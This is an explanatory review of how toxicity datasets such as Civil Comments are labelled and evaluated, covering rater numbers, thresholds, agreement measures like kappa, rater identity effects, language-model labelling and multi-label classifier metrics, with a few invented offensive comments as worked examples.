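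The number of raters per comment also varies. Three to five is common, according to Rob, while the Wikipedia data had ten. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) also gives ten for Civil Comments, with more than 100 for some comments. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports three to ten, with up to thousands for a few. Ten therefore seems to be the upper end for ordinary comments rather than the usual number. The copy described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* includes the number of toxicity raters for each comment, so users can check it.

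Kumar and colleagues tested how many raters each comment needed by collecting ten ratings for each of 200 comments. The running average was close to the ten-rater average for 37% of comments after two ratings and for 78% after five, and they settled on five. The test slightly overstates how well five ratings work, because those five are also half of the ten they are compared with. In a separate study, Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings for 1,983 comments from Jigsaw's 2018 contest and concluded that five per comment were enough to capture meaningful disagreement.

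### The questions

According to TensorFlow, Civil Comments raters judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to. "Yes, every last one of them" is harmless after "Did you eat the biscuits?" but not after "Should we throw out the Norwegians?" Jigsaw later had raters judge about 10,000 of the comments with the earlier comment in view. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged more comments toxic when they had this context. The Civil Comments labels therefore probably miss some abuse that the people in the conversation would have recognised.

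For toxicity, raters chose from four answers: "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Borkan and colleagues mention further questions about the categories but don't reproduce them. Goyal and colleagues do print a questionnaire, which they describe as the template from earlier work:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Profanity, insult, threat | Yes; no; maybe, I'm not sure |
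| Identity attack | Yes; no; I'm not sure |
| Toxicity | Very toxic; toxic; I'm not sure; not toxic |

Every rater had to answer all the category questions, and the toxicity question came last. Checking the comment for swear words, insults, threats and prejudice first may have influenced how raters judged its toxicity.

Kumar and colleagues reversed the order by having participants first rate a comment's toxicity on a five-point scale. Only those who found it at least slightly toxic then saw a list of categories to tick. If 8 comments in 100 are toxic, a rater who answers one toxicity question and four category questions about every comment gives 500 answers. Asking the category questions only about the toxic comments reduces that to 132.

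However, this order changes the labels. Suppose ten people read "That's d*mn good cake!" and all notice the swear word, but only one finds the comment even slightly toxic. If each rater answers a separate question about profanity, the comment's profanity share is 1.0. If only the rater who found it toxic can tick "profane", the share is 0.1, which is too low for the comment to count as profane at any usual threshold.

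When the toxicity question comes first, a rater who answers "not toxic" also says no to every category. A category's share can therefore never be higher than the share of raters who found the comment toxic. This makes every category a type of toxic content, so friendly swearing largely disappears from the profanity count. If the same threshold applied to every label, this format could not produce the 931 Wikipedia comments that have a category label but no toxic label. The shared "no" answers also make the categories look more closely linked.

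Borkan and colleagues don't say which order Civil Comments used. The template suggests that every rater answered the category questions, but this isn't certain. The difference between the profanity figures for Civil Comments and those of Kumar and colleagues may come from the questionnaire.

### From ten answers to one label

Suppose ten raters read the comment "People like you should go home to Norway before somebody makes you." Six mark it as an insult, four as an identity attack and three as a threat. Civil Comments stores the share of raters who chose each category, and the user then applies a threshold, customarily 0.5:

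| Category | Raters who said yes | Stored value | Label at 0.5 | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 6 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Identity attack | 4 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Threat | 3 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Profanity | 0 | 0.0 | No | No |
| Sexually explicit | 0 | 0.0 | No | No |

The raters gave 13 yes answers in total, so at least one of them saw more than one category in the comment. At a threshold of 0.5, the comment keeps only the insult label, so it is labelled the same way as "You're a fool." At 0.3, it has three labels.

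A researcher who needs exactly one label per comment could keep the category with the highest share, which here is insult. Another option is to keep the most serious category that meets the threshold. The comment is then a threat at a threshold of 0.3 but an insult at 0.5, because its threat share is too low for the higher threshold.

Labels also depend on whether a share equal to the threshold counts. The analysis script *load perspective data* accepts a share of exactly 0.5, while Duchêne and colleagues describe their rule as more than 0.5. If ten raters split five–five, the comment gets the label under the first rule but not the second. In the example, a rule of "more than 0.3" would remove the threat label.

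Chance plays a part as well. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would call the Norway comment an identity attack. If a researcher picks ten of them at random, the probability that at least five say yes is

P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(10−k), for k = 5 to 10,

which is about 37%. Another group of ten would therefore add the identity attack label more than a third of the time, although the comment and public opinion were the same. With 100 raters, the probability of reaching half falls to about 3%. Ten raters are enough for clear cases, but a label near the threshold is partly luck, and the stored share at least shows which labels those are.

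Some datasets don't count all raters equally. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* uses a trustworthiness score for each rater and gives each label a confidence score between 0.5 and 1. One way to use such trust scores is to weight each rater's vote by them. If the three people who saw a threat in the Norway comment have a trust score of 0.9 and the other seven have 0.6, the weighted share for threat is 2.7 / (2.7 + 4.2), or 0.39, compared with 0.3 without weighting. Weighting is useful if the trusted raters are more careful, but less so if they just agree with the majority more often.

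Goyal and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its average score was below zero, with "very toxic" scored as −2, "toxic" as −1, "not sure" as 0 and "not toxic" as 1. If two of five raters choose "very toxic" and three choose "not toxic", the average is −0.2 and the comment is toxic. Under a majority rule it would not be, because only 40% of the raters found it toxic. Averaging can therefore let a minority who choose "very toxic" outweigh the majority. This may be right for a serious threat, but it makes the results hard to compare with Civil Comments.

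Kumar and colleagues seem to have used a much lower threshold for their categories. They report that 67% of their comments were insults. Yet the median rating for 53% of comments was "not at all toxic", which means that at least three of the five raters never saw the list of categories for those comments. If an insult label had required three raters, at most 47% of comments could have had one, so one or two raters must have been enough. The 67% is best read as the share of comments that at least one rater found insulting.

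A high threshold can also leave a label with almost no comments. Duchêne and colleagues found only 13 severely toxic comments among 1,999,516 and dropped the label from their study. A comment presumably received the label only if most raters chose "Very Toxic" over "Toxic", and people who agree that a comment is bad often disagree about how bad it is.

### The mix in Civil Comments

In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) counted the labels in a validation split of Civil Comments, where 7,671 of the 97,320 comments were toxic. The table compares the mix of labels in this split with Duchêne and colleagues' counts for the whole collection, which has 159,782 toxic comments.

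| Category | Toxic comments in the split | Share of the split's toxic comments | Whole collection | Number per 100 toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 5,769 | 75.2% | 118,079 | 73.9 |
| Identity attack | 664 | 8.7% | 14,761 | 9.2 |
| Obscene (profanity) | 525 | 6.8% | 10,671 | 6.7 |
| Threat | 224 | 2.9% | 4,725 | 3.0 |
| Sexually explicit | 201 | 2.6% | 5,127 | 3.2 |

The two sets of figures are close, so the split is reasonably representative of the collection. They differ most, in relative terms, for sexually explicit material, probably because Lal and colleagues counted only comments that were also toxic, and some explicit comments aren't.

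The five category counts for the split add up to 7,383, 288 fewer than the number of toxic comments. At least 288 toxic comments therefore have no category label, and the real number is higher because some comments have several labels. Some of the comments without a category label may be toxic in a way that none of the categories covers. For others, most raters probably agreed that the comment was toxic but split their votes between categories, so none reached half.

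The shares of insults (three quarters) and profanity (7%) in this archive can't be generalized to all online abuse. The comments come from news sites between 2015 and 2017, where people mostly argued about the news. The archive contains only public comments, so it presumably lacks those that sites rejected before publication, and swear words and threats are easy to spot and reject. Obscene comments outnumbered insults on Wikipedia, and identity attacks outnumbered insults in the Reddit comments about sexual orientation and gender that Dacon and colleagues studied.

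The instructions may also have affected the mix if Civil Comments raters, like Goyal and colleagues' raters, were told to avoid answering "no" when in doubt about an insult. The count of threats is low partly because a veiled threat that only four raters in ten recognise falls below the threshold. The counts describe what most raters recognised in public comments on a particular group of news sites, and the mix could be very different on a private messaging service or a gaming forum.

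### The cost of labels and the use of language models

Kumar and colleagues paid participants $1 to rate 20 comments and answer some questions about themselves. At 5 cents per rating and five ratings per comment, labeling all 107,620 comments cost about $27,000, not counting the marketplace's fees. Participants took a median of 13 minutes, so they earned about $4.60 an hour, well below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. At that minimum, each rating would have cost nearly 8 cents. Goyal and colleagues collected 382,500 ratings for 25,500 comments, an average of 15 per comment, and their contractor assured them that raters got at least the local minimum wage.

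Finding 1,000 threats would take 434,000 random comments. Having ten people rate each comment would cost about $217,000, even at 5 cents a rating. Researchers have to choose between more comments, more raters per comment and better pay. Using fewer raters per comment saves money but makes labels less reliable for comments near the threshold, which include many of the veiled threats and identity attacks that are hardest to find.

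In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly used language models to label comments. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) tests whether a model can assign the Wikipedia categories without training on labelled examples. Using a model can save a lot of money. If it costs $1 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) and reads 500 tokens for each comment, including the instructions, rating all 434,000 comments once costs about $217. It can also reduce the number of people who have to read the worst messages.

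At that price, a large random sample is affordable again, at least for a first pass. The model can pick out possible threats for human raters to judge. But as with any selection by classifier score, threats the model misses will be missing from the dataset. To estimate how many it misses, people also need to rate a random sample of the comments it rejected. If they find two threats among 5,000 of 430,000 rejected comments, the model has probably missed about 170. With only two examples, however, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 600.

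Replacing the human raters completely is harder to justify. If a language model labels the Norway comment ten times, all ten labels may be "insult", and the stored value will be 1.0 instead of 0.6. That number measures how consistent the model is, not how many people would feel insulted. Using several models adds variety, but models trained on similar text may miss the same things.

A model can apply a definite rule, such as "count a call for others to use violence as a threat". Models and people also agree more closely when both follow explicit criteria than when the instructions are vague. Other labels describe people's reactions, such as whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion. A model can predict those reactions, but checking its predictions requires asking people.

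Labels from a model also cause trouble when researchers use them to test other models. If both models miss the same veiled threats, the test will count the second model's mistakes as correct. A dataset that mixes human and model labels should therefore record which ones came from people, so that researchers can test on those alone.

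## How far do people agree on the category?

People are more likely to agree that a comment is toxic than to agree on its categories. Kumar and colleagues ran the largest test of this, a survey of 17,280 people in the United States. Five people judged each comment, and those who found it toxic could tick threat, insult, profanity, identity attack, sexual harassment or "other" as their reasons.

Five people rated each comment, and their toxicity ratings differed for 85% of comments. Even when all five found a comment toxic, they ticked identical sets of categories only 0.4% of the time. Each group of five rated the same 20 comments, so the researchers also calculated each group's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The median group scored 0.10 and the best scored 0.57.

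### How kappa works

Kappa compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters read 100 comments and each marks 30 as insults. They both say "yes" to 20 comments and "no" to 60, so they agree on 80%. If each had handed out 30 labels at random, they would both say "yes" to 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and "no" to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), which makes 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

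Now suppose each rater marks three of the 100 comments as threats, but only one comment is marked by both. They agree on 96% of comments, but they would agree on 94.2% by chance, so kappa is only 0.31. Their kappa is lower for threats than for insults, even though they agree more often, because nearly all of their agreement is on comments that plainly contain no threat.

The same pattern appears in real labels. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters agreed on more than 97% of tweets for both scams and adult content, but kappa was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. Scams were rare and also harder to label consistently. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reported only raw agreement, 97.7%, because toxic posts were so scarce among the 384 randomly chosen posts that three experienced researchers labelled. Raw agreement and kappa are both hard to interpret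 without the label's base rate.

Kappa also depends on who the raters are. In *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* (Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues, 2016), trained Yahoo staff and untrained crowd workers labeled comments from Yahoo's news and finance pages. The raters first decided whether a comment was abusive, then whether it contained hate speech, derogatory language or profanity, and they could choose more than one.

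| Raters | Kappa for abusive or clean | Kappa for the kind of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Crowd workers | 0.40 | 0.21 |

In both groups, kappa fell by nearly half when raters had to name the kind of abuse. But the trained staff agreed slightly more on the kind of abuse than the crowd workers did on whether there was any. So some of the disagreement in Kumar and colleagues' survey probably comes from using untrained participants.

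### Why whole sets of categories rarely match

Kumar and colleagues counted two people as agreeing only if they ticked exactly the same boxes. Five categories allow 31 combinations of at least one tick, and the "other" box raises that to 63. If one person ticks insult and threat, and another ticks insult, threat and profanity, they agree on four of the five categories but are counted as disagreeing, just as they would be if one had ticked only profanity and the other only sexual harassment.

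Requiring people to agree on all five categories at once is a strict test. Suppose every comment has a usual answer for each category, and each person gives that answer 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five people then agree on a given category about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵). They agree on all five categories only 0.4% of the time (0.33⁵), which happens to match the survey's figure. If each category applied to half of the comments, kappa would be 0.36 for a single category but only 0.12 for whole sets.

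Real people's answers aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't measure how well the participants agreed on each category. It does show that a figure as low as 0.4% is possible even if everyone gives the usual answer four times out of five. But a kappa of 0.36 is still weak, so a less strict measure would probably not show good agreement in the survey.

Kappa can be high even with strict matching. The two coders in the survey's pilot study also had to choose identical sets of themes to count as agreeing, and their kappa was about 0.9 or more. They worked from an agreed list of themes, while the survey's participants each had to decide what counted as an insult or a threat.

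People have more chances to disagree when there are more categories. For *The Landscape of Toxicity*, two researchers using eleven categories reached an agreement of only 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They attributed the low score to the 2,048 possible combinations of labels.

Other measures give partial credit. The Jaccard index divides the number of categories that both people ticked by the number that at least one of them ticked, so the pair who differed only over profanity would score two thirds. MASI, a variant of the Jaccard index, lowers the score when the two sets of categories don't match exactly. It lowers the score less if one set contains the other than if each includes a category the other lacks.

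The agreement score can depend more on the choice of measure than on the raters. In an example from *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), three people labelled four sentences from news articles using a list of 31 kinds of bias. The same answers scored 0.23 on a measure like kappa, 0.51 on MASI and 0.90 on AC1, which corrects for chance in a different way. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the measure before seeing the results and reporting agreement and base rates for each label. Kumar and colleagues have released the individual answers from their survey, so other researchers could still follow these recommendations for the five categories.

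### Overlap that comes from pooling answers

In the survey, 67% of comments were insults, 52% profanity, 51% identity attacks, 31% threats and 18% sexual harassment. These shares add up to 219%, which seems to mean that the average comment belongs to about two categories. But a comment apparently got a label if even one of its five raters ticked that category. Two labels on a comment may therefore come from two people who disagree, as in this invented example:

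| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters tick | Insult and threat | Insult |
| The other two tick | Insult and threat | Threat |
| Labels if one tick is enough | Insult and threat | Insult and threat |
| Labels if most raters must agree | Insult and threat | Insult |
| Raters who saw both | 5 | 0 |

Comment A shows true overlap because each person saw both an insult and a threat in it. Nobody saw both in comment B, but pooling the answers gives it the same two labels.

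The 219% total is a poor guide to how many categories each rater saw in a comment. Raters chose an average of 2.19 categories per comment if all five agreed on every label, but only 0.44 if each label came from a single rater. Pooling the raters' labels can also make a category look very common. If each of five raters independently had a 20% chance of calling a comment an insult, 67% of comments would get at least one insult label.

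The same problem affects the survey's most toxic comments, at least 74% of which had labels for both insult and identity attack. More people tick a box when a comment is very hostile, so the pooled labels would overlap more even if each person ticked only one. True overlap may well be greater in these comments too, but the pooled figures can't show it.

Civil Comments stores the share of raters who chose each category, which allows a partial check. If 70% of raters see an insult and 60% see a threat, between 30% and 60% must have seen both. If the shares are 60% and 40%, as for comment B, nobody may have seen both. Counting how many categories each person chose is the surest method, but it requires the individual answers.

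Even then, some apparent disagreements may be harmless. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, separates mistakes from cases in which the different answers were all correct. It also sets aside disagreements that merely followed from an earlier one. Some raters who ticked only "insult" for comment B might agree that it was also a threat if asked. Raters who find one good reason to call a comment toxic may not look for another, and in that case pooling recovers a label they missed.

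### Do different groups see different categories?

Goyal and colleagues tested whether raters' identities affect the labels they choose. They formed a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of raters who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 Civil Comments messages. A third of the messages mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither.

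The researchers scored each answer about a category as −1 for "yes", 0 for "not sure" and 1 for "no". They counted a disagreement as large when the average scores of two pools differed by at least one point. They also calculated odds ratios, which compare two pools' odds of a "yes" (the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no"). A ratio below 1 here means the control pool was less likely to see the category.

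| Category | Large disagreement, control and African American pools | Large disagreement, control and LGBTQ pools | Odds ratio, control to African American | Odds ratio, control to LGBTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 8.5% | 8.5% | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Identity attack | 5.7% | 6.2% | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Profanity | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Threat | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Threats had the fewest large disagreements, yet their odds ratios were the furthest from 1. Both results can hold because most comments contain nothing like a threat, so all the raters say "no" and the pools' averages are the same. Suppose only 1% of comments contain a possible threat, and two pools disagree sharply about 40% of those. They then disagree sharply about only 0.4% of all comments.

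An odds ratio is relative, so it can be far from 1 even when few answers differ. If control raters see a threat 1% of the time, a ratio of 0.714 means that African American raters see one about 1.4% of the time, which is 40% more often but only four more threat labels per 1,000 answers. For insults, suppose African American raters say "yes" 20% of the time. With a ratio of 1.066, control raters say "yes" about 21% of the time, a gap of ten answers per 1,000, which is larger than the gap for threats although the ratio is much closer to 1.

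Rarity makes an odds ratio easier to shift, though it doesn't by itself push the ratio away from 1. A few busy raters with a broad idea of what counts as a threat could supply four extra labels per 1,000 answers. But the survey by Kumar and colleagues gives some reason to think the difference is real. Among comments that participants found toxic, the odds of seeing a comment as a threat were 1.87 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for other participants, compared with 1.39 times for an insult and 1.27 times for an identity attack. The odds of seeing a threat were also 1.59 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. Past experience may make people quicker to recognise a threat, though the survey can't establish the cause.

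Odds ratios can also miss disagreement, because they compare how often two pools say "yes", not whether they say it about the same comments. For insults, the ratios were close to 1 even though large disagreements were more common than for any other category, because the disagreements went in both directions and largely cancelled out. For profanity, the ratios were also close to 1 but large disagreements were rare, so there is little sign that these groups saw it differently.

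Comments that mentioned an identity group made up 71% of those with large disagreements about toxicity, compared with about half of those on which the rater pools' average ratings were equal. One comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. All five LGBTQ raters found it toxic, but none of the control raters did. The LGBTQ raters were more lenient about another comment, which sarcastically claimed that Jesus told people to love their neighbours unless they were gay. Four of the five control raters found it toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did, presumably because they saw that its writer was mocking prejudice.

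Raters' beliefs affect their ratings, as do their identities. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). People with traditionalist views rated vulgar language as more toxic. A rater can therefore be strict about profanity but lenient about identity attacks, so a single correction for each rater's strictness, as in the Rasch model, would not be enough.

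### Stricter rules or more opinions?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to deal with such disagreement. In prescriptive labelling, researchers write detailed rules and ask raters to apply them regardless of their own views. In descriptive labelling, researchers ask raters for their own views and keep the disagreement as data.

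Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for deciding whether the same 200 tweets were hateful.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the definition with detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition alone did not improve agreement, which is worrying for the five categories because their published definitions are mostly one sentence long. The experiment used only one yes-or-no question, so the 0.78 agreement reached with detailed rules may not carry over exactly to five categories. But the result suggests that much of the disagreement would disappear if researchers settled borderline cases in advance, such as whether wishing harm on someone is a threat.

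Better agreement doesn't make the labels right. A rule could make every rater call "The minister handled the flood badly" an insult, and kappa would be high even though the label was wrong. Prescriptive labels suit a website that wants its staff or software to apply its moderation policy consistently. When raters disagree, either somebody has misapplied the rules or the rules need revising. Written rules also let outsiders see and challenge the choices behind the labels.

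No set of rules covers every comment. *Anti-AI in the Wild* used rules for borderline cases, such as treating criticism of AI companies as non-toxic unless it became rude or insulting. Its three researchers still reached a kappa of only 0.69 before discussing their answers, in a sample from more polarised communities where toxic posts were common enough to calculate it.

Descriptive labels are better for finding out how people react to comments, or for training software to predict the reactions of different groups. But five raters can't represent a population. Röttger and colleagues estimate that doing so would take dozens or even hundreds of raters per comment. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless click when there is no official right answer.

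In *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) examined 60 of their relabelled Wikipedia comments on which raters had split three to two over whether the comment was toxic. In 41 of them, it was open to interpretation whether the comment was an insult. Twelve attacked something other than a person, such as somebody's edits. Only 11 had a clear answer that some raters had missed. The researchers had deliberately chosen many borderline comments, so mistakes may explain more of the disagreement elsewhere.

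The same raters also marked vulgar words, but they hardly agreed at all (alpha = 0.05). Goyal and colleagues found little disagreement about profanity, but their task was different. Pachinger and colleagues defined vulgarity as language unsuitable for civilised discourse, which is much broader than swearing, and raters had to mark the exact words. Even for profanity, raters agree easily only if the definition is narrow.

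Rules can settle more disputes about profanity and threats than about insults, because many disputes about profanity and threats concern what the category should include. People who accept the same definition of an insult may still disagree about whether a remark shows contempt. A dataset can give raters firm rules and still publish every individual answer.

### Can a language model estimate a group's view?

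Asking enough people from every group is expensive, so researchers have tested whether a language model can predict how a group would rate a comment. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic. At least 50 members of each group had already rated every comment. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

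Matching the average of four women's answers is easier than it may seem. If 60% of women would find a comment toxic, one woman's answer, which counts as either 0% or 100%, misses that figure by 60 or 40 percentage points. The average of four women's answers typically misses by about 24 points, so a model that is off by the same amount does just as well. Averages from larger groups of people come steadily closer to the true figure, while asking the same model again helps little.

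Amin and colleagues found that the errors grew for narrower groups and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were also better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting a model reason at length before answering sometimes made its estimates worse, because it began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions. Newer models may do better on all of this, but even if their predictions are accurate, people affected by a decision may have a right to be asked.

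The study tested overall toxicity, so it doesn't show how well a model would estimate the share of people who see a threat or an identity attack. Such estimates also wouldn't solve the problem of pooled labels. If a model correctly predicted that 60% of a group would see an insult in a comment and 40% a threat, those figures wouldn't show whether any one person would see both.

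## How well do automatic classifiers tell the categories apart?

Automatic classifiers recognise explicit swearing and open insults fairly reliably. They do much worse on identity attacks, because they often mistake a mention of a group for an attack on it and miss hostility expressed in polite language. A single average score can hide these differences, and can even hide a complete failure to detect threats.

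### One yes-or-no output per category

A typical classifier converts a comment into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning, then uses that list to calculate a score for each category. Duchêne and colleagues built their Civil Comments classifiers this way. Most of the classifiers used a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to produce the numbers. Two further layers turned the numbers into six scores, one for overall toxicity and one for each of the five categories.

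The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts each raw score z into a number between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the binary cross-entropy, summed over the categories c:

L = −Σ [y_c ln p_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − p_c)],

where y_c is 1 if the comment has the label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to the angry neighbour's message, "Move your d*mn car, you halfwit, or I'll break your fingers":

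| | Profanity | Insult | Threat | Identity attack | Sexually explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to L | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The total is 1.86. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the low threat score, so training on this message will mainly raise that score. Because each category has its own term, a high insult score doesn't lower the threat score.

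A single-label classifier usually replaces the sigmoid with the softmax function, which makes the scores sum to one:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k), summed over all categories k.

If the raw scores are 3 for profanity, insult and threat and −3 for the other two categories, the sigmoid gives the first three 0.95 each. Softmax gives them 0.33 each, so none would pass a threshold of 0.5. Softmax is suitable when categories exclude one another, but not when they overlap, because a higher score for threat lowers the probability it gives to insult.

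Researchers sometimes reduce a comment's separate scores to one label. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of people's exchanges with AI on social media, scored comments with Detoxify. If a comment's overall toxicity was above 0.9, the researchers checked the categories in a fixed order and kept the first one to pass its threshold. Obscenity came before threat, and its threshold was 0.6 instead of 0.9. The neighbour's message would therefore probably be labelled obscene, and the results would not record the threat.

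Other methods use the fact that some categories often occur together. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, counted how often each pair of categories applied to the same item, then used a network based on those counts to adjust each category's score in light of related categories. They measured the effect with mean average precision, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every item that belongs in a category above every item that doesn't. The adjustment raised it from 0.483 to 0.503 on one dataset and by 0.015 on two others.

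That is a small gain, and the method may mistake harmless swearing for insults. About seven in ten obscene Wikipedia comments are also insults, so a classifier that relies on this link may give "Where's the d*mn bus?" too high an insult score.

### How a missing threat disappears in an average

With a threshold of 0.5, the scores in the example produce the labels profanity and insult but miss the threat. Three common measures treat this mistake very differently:

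| Measure | What it counts | Result for the neighbour's message |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether all five decisions are right | 0 |
| Hamming loss | The share of decisions that are wrong | 1 in 5, or 0.2 |
| F1 for each category | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1 for profanity and insult, 0 for threat |

TP is the number of labels the classifier correctly assigned, FP the number it wrongly assigned and FN the number it missed. F1 is undefined here for identity attacks and sexually explicit material because all three numbers are zero.

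Exact match penalizes one missed label as heavily as five wrong ones. Hamming loss can be too lenient, because it gives credit for every category that is correctly absent. Ten thousand typical Civil Comments messages have about 591 labels for insult, 74 for identity attack, 53 for obscene, 26 for sexually explicit and 24 for threat. A program that never assigned any label would make 768 mistakes in 50,000 decisions and be right 98.5% of the time.

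Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the true labels in each category, and 80% of the labels it assigns are right. The table compares it with a second classifier that is just as good in the other categories but never finds a threat.

| Measure | Finds 80% of threats | Never finds a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming loss | 0.61% | 0.64% |
| F1 with all labels pooled (micro-F1) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Average of the five F1 scores (macro-F1) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
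| F1 for threats | 0.80 | 0 |

Hamming loss and micro-F1 barely change, because threats make up only 24 of the 768 labels. Macro-F1 gives every category equal weight, so it falls to 0.64, but only the separate category scores show whether the classifier is mediocre at everything or useless for threats.

Results on Civil Comments also vary widely by measure. Duchêne and colleagues report that RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, had an AUROC of 0.98 but a macro-F1 of only 0.47. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen comment with a label gets a higher score than one without it. The classifier found most of the true labels (recall of 0.89) but also assigned many false ones (precision of 0.38).

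This gap is wider for rare categories. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other comments. Among 10,000 comments, it finds about 22 threats but raises 100 false alarms, so only 18% of its threat labels are right. Insults are more common, so the same rates give 532 correct labels and 94 false alarms, and 85% of its insult labels are right.

Duchêne and colleagues also trained their classifiers on a set in which half the comments had at least one label. That share is far higher than in the full collection, and the difference probably led to more false alarms. A version of RoBERTa trained to give extra weight to labeled comments found slightly more of them, but its macro-F1 fell to 0.35. Extra weight makes a classifier less likely to miss rare categories but more likely to raise false alarms, so whether it helps depends on which mistake matters more.

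### When the test has only one correct answer

A classifier can also lose marks for correct answers when the test's own labels are incomplete. Suppose a test labels the neighbour's message only as "threat", and a classifier correctly labels it "profanity, insult, threat". Two of the three labels count as false alarms. A classifier that gives only "threat" gets full marks, even if it never detects insults that accompany threats.

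*GMP* (2026) criticises moderation tests for treating violations as mutually exclusive. To correct this, Kou and colleagues relabelled existing datasets with fifteen categories based on OpenAI's usage policy. One person from a group of six labelled each of the 88,762 training items with only the most obvious category. For each validation and test item, ten people ticked every category that applied, and a majority vote decided the labels. The paper reports 15,063 of these fully labelled items, but the dataset sizes it lists add up to only 10,000.

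The fully labelled items have 24,034 labels, which is 1.6 per item if there are 15,063 items or 2.4 if there are 10,000. With only one correct answer recorded per item, a perfect classifier would have between 37% and 58% of its labels marked wrong. This error is systematic, because it is largest for items with several kinds of harm.

The new tests, which contain requests to AI systems and the systems' answers, are less useful for the five categories than their size suggests. They group threats, insults and identity attacks under "hateful or violent content", so they can't show whether a classifier separates threats from insults. Other categories in the tests cover topics such as malware and unauthorised financial advice.

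The quality of the labels is also uncertain. Kou and colleagues call their sixteen raters experts, but this meant that they were affiliated with a university and had a background in machine learning. All sixteen were men from one country, and most weren't native English speakers. If the same ten people labelled every test and validation item, each judged at least 10,000 items for $100. They probably didn't all consider fifteen categories carefully every time.

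### Can software fill in the missing labels?

Labelling every item for every category is expensive, so Kou and colleagues propose inferring the missing labels. Their method assumes that similar items have similar labels. For each category, it ranks the training items by how likely they are to belong, then labels the top items in the same proportion as in the fully labelled validation set. If 2% of validation items involve fraud, the top 2% of training items get the fraud label.

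They also present a theorem that training on inferred labels leads to an expected error no higher than treating every missing label as absent. The argument measures the unreliability of the training labels by ξ, the highest probability that a label is wrong for any item and category. An earlier result gives a number of training items that is enough to keep the error below a chosen level with high probability. That number is roughly proportional to 1/θ, where

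θ = c log[2 / (1 + ξ)]

and c is a constant. More reliable labels make ξ smaller and θ larger, so fewer items are enough. If inference lowered ξ from 0.8 to 0.5, for example, the required number would fall by a factor of about 2.7.

Kou and colleagues' proof depends on the claim that inferring missing labels is at least as reliable as treating them as absent. They assert this because inference uses extra knowledge, but they don't prove it, and it can be false. Suppose 24 of 10,000 comments are threats and 12 of those lack the label. Treating missing labels as absent leaves 12 errors. An inference method that finds all 12 but also labels 30 harmless comments as threats produces 30 errors. In the proof, ξ for the simpler approach is calculated only from missed labels because that approach never adds a false one, whereas inference can both miss labels and add false ones.

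Even if the assumption holds, the conclusion doesn't follow. The formula gives a number of items that is enough to guarantee a low error, but a classifier may need fewer. A method with a smaller guaranteed number may therefore still need more items in practice than one with a larger number. The theorem gives a reason to try inferred labels, but it doesn't establish that they work better.

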